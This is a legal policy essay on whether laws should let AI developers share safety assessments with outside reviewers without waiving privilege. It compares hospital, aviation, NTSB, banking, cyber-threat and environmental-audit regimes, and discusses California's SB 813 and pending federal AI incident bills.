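The act doesn't protect the patient's medical record, billing information or any other original record. It also doesn't protect information that a hospital keeps separately from its reporting system. A hospital therefore cannot hide a chart by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation.

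A Florida hospital tested that limit in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017) by claiming the federal privilege for reports of adverse incidents that state law required it to keep. The Florida Supreme Court held that the act did not cover the reports, because the hospital had not made them solely for a patient safety organisation. If an AI law copied the hospital model, a court could refuse to protect any assessment that SB 53 or another statute already required. A legislature that wanted to protect required assessments would have to do so expressly.

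### Aviation

Pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it and removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. The FAA also normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

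Airlines run similar programmes for their own staff, and a federal statute lets the FAA promise to keep voluntary safety information secret. The promise covers only the agency's copy, and courts disagree about whether the airline's copy is privileged. A federal court in Florida recognised a qualified privilege for such reports in litigation over a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a court in Kentucky refused to do so in a case about a crash at Lexington that killed 49 people. An AI law that protected only the regulator's copy would leave developers similarly unsure whether their own copies were protected.

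Federal law bars litigants from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. The board's regulations apply this ban to its report on probable cause but let litigants use its investigators' factual reports. Airlines and manufacturers lend the board their engineers, but they may not send anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The companies must follow the board's directions, and they give it information that their lawyers might prefer to withhold.

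Critics of the Hugging Face investigation wanted investigators of AI incidents to have the NTSB's access and independence. If Congress copied all of the NTSB's rules, victims would lose the right to show a jury the investigators' conclusion about the cause.

### Banks and cyber threats

Bank supervisors expect to read almost everything, including legal advice. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives privileged material to a supervisor can still assert the privilege against everyone else. This is called selective waiver, and nearly every federal appeals court has refused to create it without a statute. The statute protects only material that was already privileged, and it imposes no duties on the bank beyond the supervision it already faces.

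The statute also covers only the recipients it names. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it did not add the new agency to the statute's list. Banks worried that showing the bureau privileged documents would waive their protection, and Congress amended the statute in 2012 to add the bureau. A non-waiver law for AI would need to name outside evaluators expressly, because a court would be unlikely to add them.

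The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) encourages companies to share "cyber threat indicators", such as a newly found software vulnerability or a sign of an intrusion. A company that shares an indicator with the federal government under the act does not waive any privilege or trade-secret protection. The act also protects the company from liability for sharing indicators with the government or other companies if it first removes personal information unrelated to the threat.

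The cyber information-sharing law lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). As of 23 November 2026 it was in force but due to expire on 11 December (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal because he wants the renewal to restrict government pressure on social media companies.

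CISA 2015 would cover only some AI safety findings. A flaw that a model discovered in widely used software would probably count as a threat indicator, but an assessment of whether the model could help make a biological weapon would not. Michael Daniel, who leads an industry group for sharing threat information, told Roll Call in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should update them. He gave the example of distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy of it.

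| Law | What it protects | Who may receive it | What a plaintiff can still seek | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety act | Analyses made for a patient safety organisation | That organisation, and others in limited cases | Medical records and other original records | Report through a separate system under a contract |
| Aviation reporting rules | The government's copy of voluntary reports | NASA or the FAA | The facts; courts disagree about the airline's copy | Report promptly and meet the programme's conditions |
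| NTSB rule | The board's accident report | Everyone, since the board publishes it | Factual reports, witnesses and maintenance records | Cooperate with investigators |
| Bank-examination statute | Material that is already privileged | Listed bank supervisors | Everything unprivileged | Nothing beyond ordinary supervision |
| CISA 2015 | Existing privileges and trade secrets in shared threat indicators | The federal government | The company's own logs and records | Remove unrelated personal information |

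### Whether protection increases reporting

In 2001, Denmark made air traffic controllers' safety reports confidential and largely protected the controllers who filed them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year after the change, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international working group on aviation safety. Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the legal protection alone. The increase also doesn't show that flying became safer.

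The evidence from American hospitals is favourable but weaker. The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59% of the general acute-care hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organisation. Among those, 80% said its feedback had helped prevent future harm. These are hospitals' opinions of a service they had chosen to use, and nobody compared their injury rates with what they would have been without the privilege. Some hospitals also said they were unsure how far the legal protection went.

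State laws on environmental audits are closer to the AI problem, because they concern companies looking for their own violations. Oregon passed the first in 1993, and more than 20 states followed. Some of these laws protect an audit report from use in court, usually only if the company promptly fixes what it found. Others reduce or remove the penalty for violations the company reports. The EPA opposed secrecy for audits and offered lower penalties instead.

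A survey of manufacturing plants in states with and without these laws, published by the National Conference of State Legislatures in 1998, found that the laws had no significant effect on how much plants audited or disclosed. But *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008), which studied disclosures under the EPA's programme, found that plants were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action, and also if state law gave them immunity for what they reported. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied Michigan plants that had audited themselves and found little evidence of better long-term compliance with hazardous-waste rules.

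These studies are all observational, and states that pass such laws may differ from other states in other ways. Still, the evidence for immunity from penalties is stronger than the evidence for keeping documents secret. This makes sense because a company that reports a violation mostly cares what the regulator will do to it. The effect of recent inspections also suggests that protection works best when a company expects somebody to find the problem anyway.

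The lapses in CISA 2015 offer another small test of whether companies need legal protection to share threat data. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the first lapse seems to have had a limited effect. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining. But the lapses were short, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the law. One bill would have protected them retroactively. Industry groups lobbying for renewal told House leaders that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, depended on the law.

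### What injured people lose

A hospital's analysis of its own mistake may be the clearest account of what went wrong. An injured patient who can't read it has to pay an expert to work out the same thing from the medical records, and some patients can't afford one. Under the NTSB rule, crash victims likewise have to prove the cause again with their own witnesses.

Defenders reply that the facts remain available. The patient still has the chart and can question the nurse, and the crash victim has the factual reports. They add that without protection the hospital might never have written the analysis, so the patient has lost nothing. This reply is persuasive only if protection produces analyses that would not otherwise exist, and the environmental survey gives some reason to doubt that it does.

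The reply is also less convincing for AI. A medical expert can reconstruct a treatment from a good chart, but an expert may need the model to interpret a developer's test records, and the developer may have deleted it. A law that relied on raw records would therefore have to require developers to keep them and the instructions and tools needed to repeat a test.

A hospital usually writes its privileged safety analysis after a patient has been hurt, so the document cannot show that the hospital knew of the danger beforehand. A dangerous-capability assessment is written before the injury and may be the best proof that the AI developer had notice of the danger. Raw test records can show what the model did, but only the assessment or the messages about it may show that managers understood the result. Extending the hospital privilege to assessments made before release would therefore hurt victims'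 cases much more than the privilege does in medicine.

That objection is weaker for reviews of incidents. Federal courts already bar plaintiffs from using a defendant's repairs after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. Protecting the opinions in a developer's analysis of an incident would follow the same reasoning, as long as victims could obtain the logs. A sensible law would remove the protection if the developer ignored the analysis and a second incident followed, because the first analysis would then be evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

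### SB 813

California came closest to giving AI developers legal protection in return for outside review. An early draft of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI systems. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a presumption that might have protected developers in civil cases involving certified models.

The bill no longer included that protection when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides only that an audit meeting a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can point to the audit as evidence of care, but a jury can still find the developer negligent. The provision also helps plaintiffs, who could argue that a developer's failure to get such an audit is relevant too, although the law doesn't address that directly.

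Under SB 813, AI developers can choose whether to hire an "independent verification organization", an auditor with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency must set criteria for designating these auditors by January 2028. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

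The law has no provisions on privilege or waiver. A developer that shows one of these organisations a privileged report runs the same risk of waiver as with any other evaluator. An organisation may redact trade secrets from the annual report it sends the state, but that report mainly covers the organisation's own methods, funding and conflicts of interest.

Dropping the presumption was probably right, because a developer with a certificate could have invoked it against people harmed by a danger the certifier never tested for. California could have kept a narrower incentive by protecting what a developer shares during the audit.

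### Safe harbours for outside researchers

"Safe harbour" sometimes refers to a different kind of protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) focused on protecting researchers who test public models without the developer's invitation. Companies' terms of service often prohibit tests that try to make a model misbehave, and some researchers had lost their accounts while running such tests in good faith. Others feared lawsuits, or shared their results only with a few close contacts.

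Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect researchers from losing their accounts. The company could let trusted universities or non-profits authorise researchers, or give researchers a transparent way to appeal a suspension.

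These commitments protect researchers from the developer, but they don't protect the developer from lawsuits by injured users or give researchers any right to read its internal findings. They might add to a developer's legal risk, because a researcher who reports a serious flaw gives the company notice of it, though that notice is also a good reason for the public to want these commitments. They can't replace access to unpublished findings, since outside researchers usually test a model after its release and with its safeguards on.

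### Proposals in Congress

Several bills would have the federal government collect information about AI incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes protections for sensitive and classified information, but no rule on waiver of privilege.

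Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create an independent five-member board that would investigate major cyber incidents. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings. People could report near misses anonymously, much as pilots do. A subpoena would have helped after the Hugging Face attack, when investigators could see only the records OpenAI supplied.

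On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a cyber and AI investigations board inside the federal cybersecurity agency. The board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports instead that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings.

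If the board merely declines to assign blame, a plaintiff might still quote its report to a jury. If nobody can face liability based on the board's findings, a court might exclude the report, as it would an NTSB report on probable cause, and that could decide the lawsuit. Victims would lose little under either version if they could still obtain the developer's own logs and messages.

None of the AI bills described here appears to let a company share a document with outside evaluators without losing privilege. A rule that did only this would leave the company's liability unchanged. It would therefore be much less open to the criticism in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, in which the privacy group EPIC criticises a separate Senate proposal to limit major technology firms' liability and states' power to enforce the law against them.

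### A simple rule for AI

A non-waiver rule could let a developer show safety material to a qualified reviewer without waiving its legal protections against anyone else, while keeping the underlying facts and raw test records discoverable. Schwarcz and colleagues proposed a similar exchange for data breaches, but theirs would create a new protection rather than only preserve existing ones.

The rule would change very little for most safety findings, because they were probably never privileged. It would help a developer that had tested a model only through its lawyers. The developer could show the lawyers' report to an evaluator, who could judge the developer's reasoning. A plaintiff could demand the prompts, answers and scores, but not the lawyers' advice.

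The second half of the rule, which says that raw records "stay" discoverable, needs stronger wording. In the discrimination case against Workday, a judge held that the data and results of tests designed by lawyers were privileged. Records like these would not become discoverable under that wording, so a developer could keep them from plaintiffs. The law would have to make raw records discoverable regardless of who directed the test. Lawyers would object that this reveals their thinking, since their choice of prompts can show which claims they fear. Legislators could answer by limiting the provision to tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, where the questions are mostly technical. Prompts that lawyers write for an actual lawsuit could keep their protection.

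The duty to produce raw test records should apply to every large developer, and those that also let in an outside reviewer should get non-waiver in return. If the duty applied only to developers that chose outside review, a developer with alarming results could keep them private by refusing the review.

A rule about what the developer shares does not cover the reviewer's reply, such as a letter warning that the safeguards don't work. Protecting such letters would encourage more reviews, but it would also let a developer ignore a clear warning and withhold it from the people the developer later harmed. It would be better to protect drafts and preliminary questions but leave the final opinion discoverable. Federal rules already treat expert witnesses in roughly this way, shielding drafts of their reports and most of their exchanges with the lawyers who hired them.

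Under this compromise, a developer that intends to release its model anyway still has a reason to avoid review, and non-waiver doesn't make companies run tests they would otherwise skip. Only a duty to test or to get a review would change that.

How easily developers could abuse the rule would depend on how it defined a qualified reviewer. If any consultant counted, a company could name its own public-relations adviser as the reviewer. California could use the organisations it designates under SB 813, or the registry of AI auditors under AB 1405, which Newsom signed at the same time (CIO Dive). Neither will be ready before 2028. Until then, a legislature could require technical experience, no financial interest in the developer, payment that doesn't depend on the conclusion, and freedom to publish conclusions that reveal no secrets.

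A state could not do all of this alone. Federal privilege law applies to federal claims, and other states' courts might not follow California's rule. A San Francisco developer that relied on that rule could still be held to have waived privilege in a federal case in New York. Judges cannot solve this by amending the Federal Rules of Evidence on their own, because changes to privilege need Congress's approval. Congress has already written non-waiver clauses for bank supervisors and cyber threats, so it could write one for AI evaluators, preferably one that does not expire soon.
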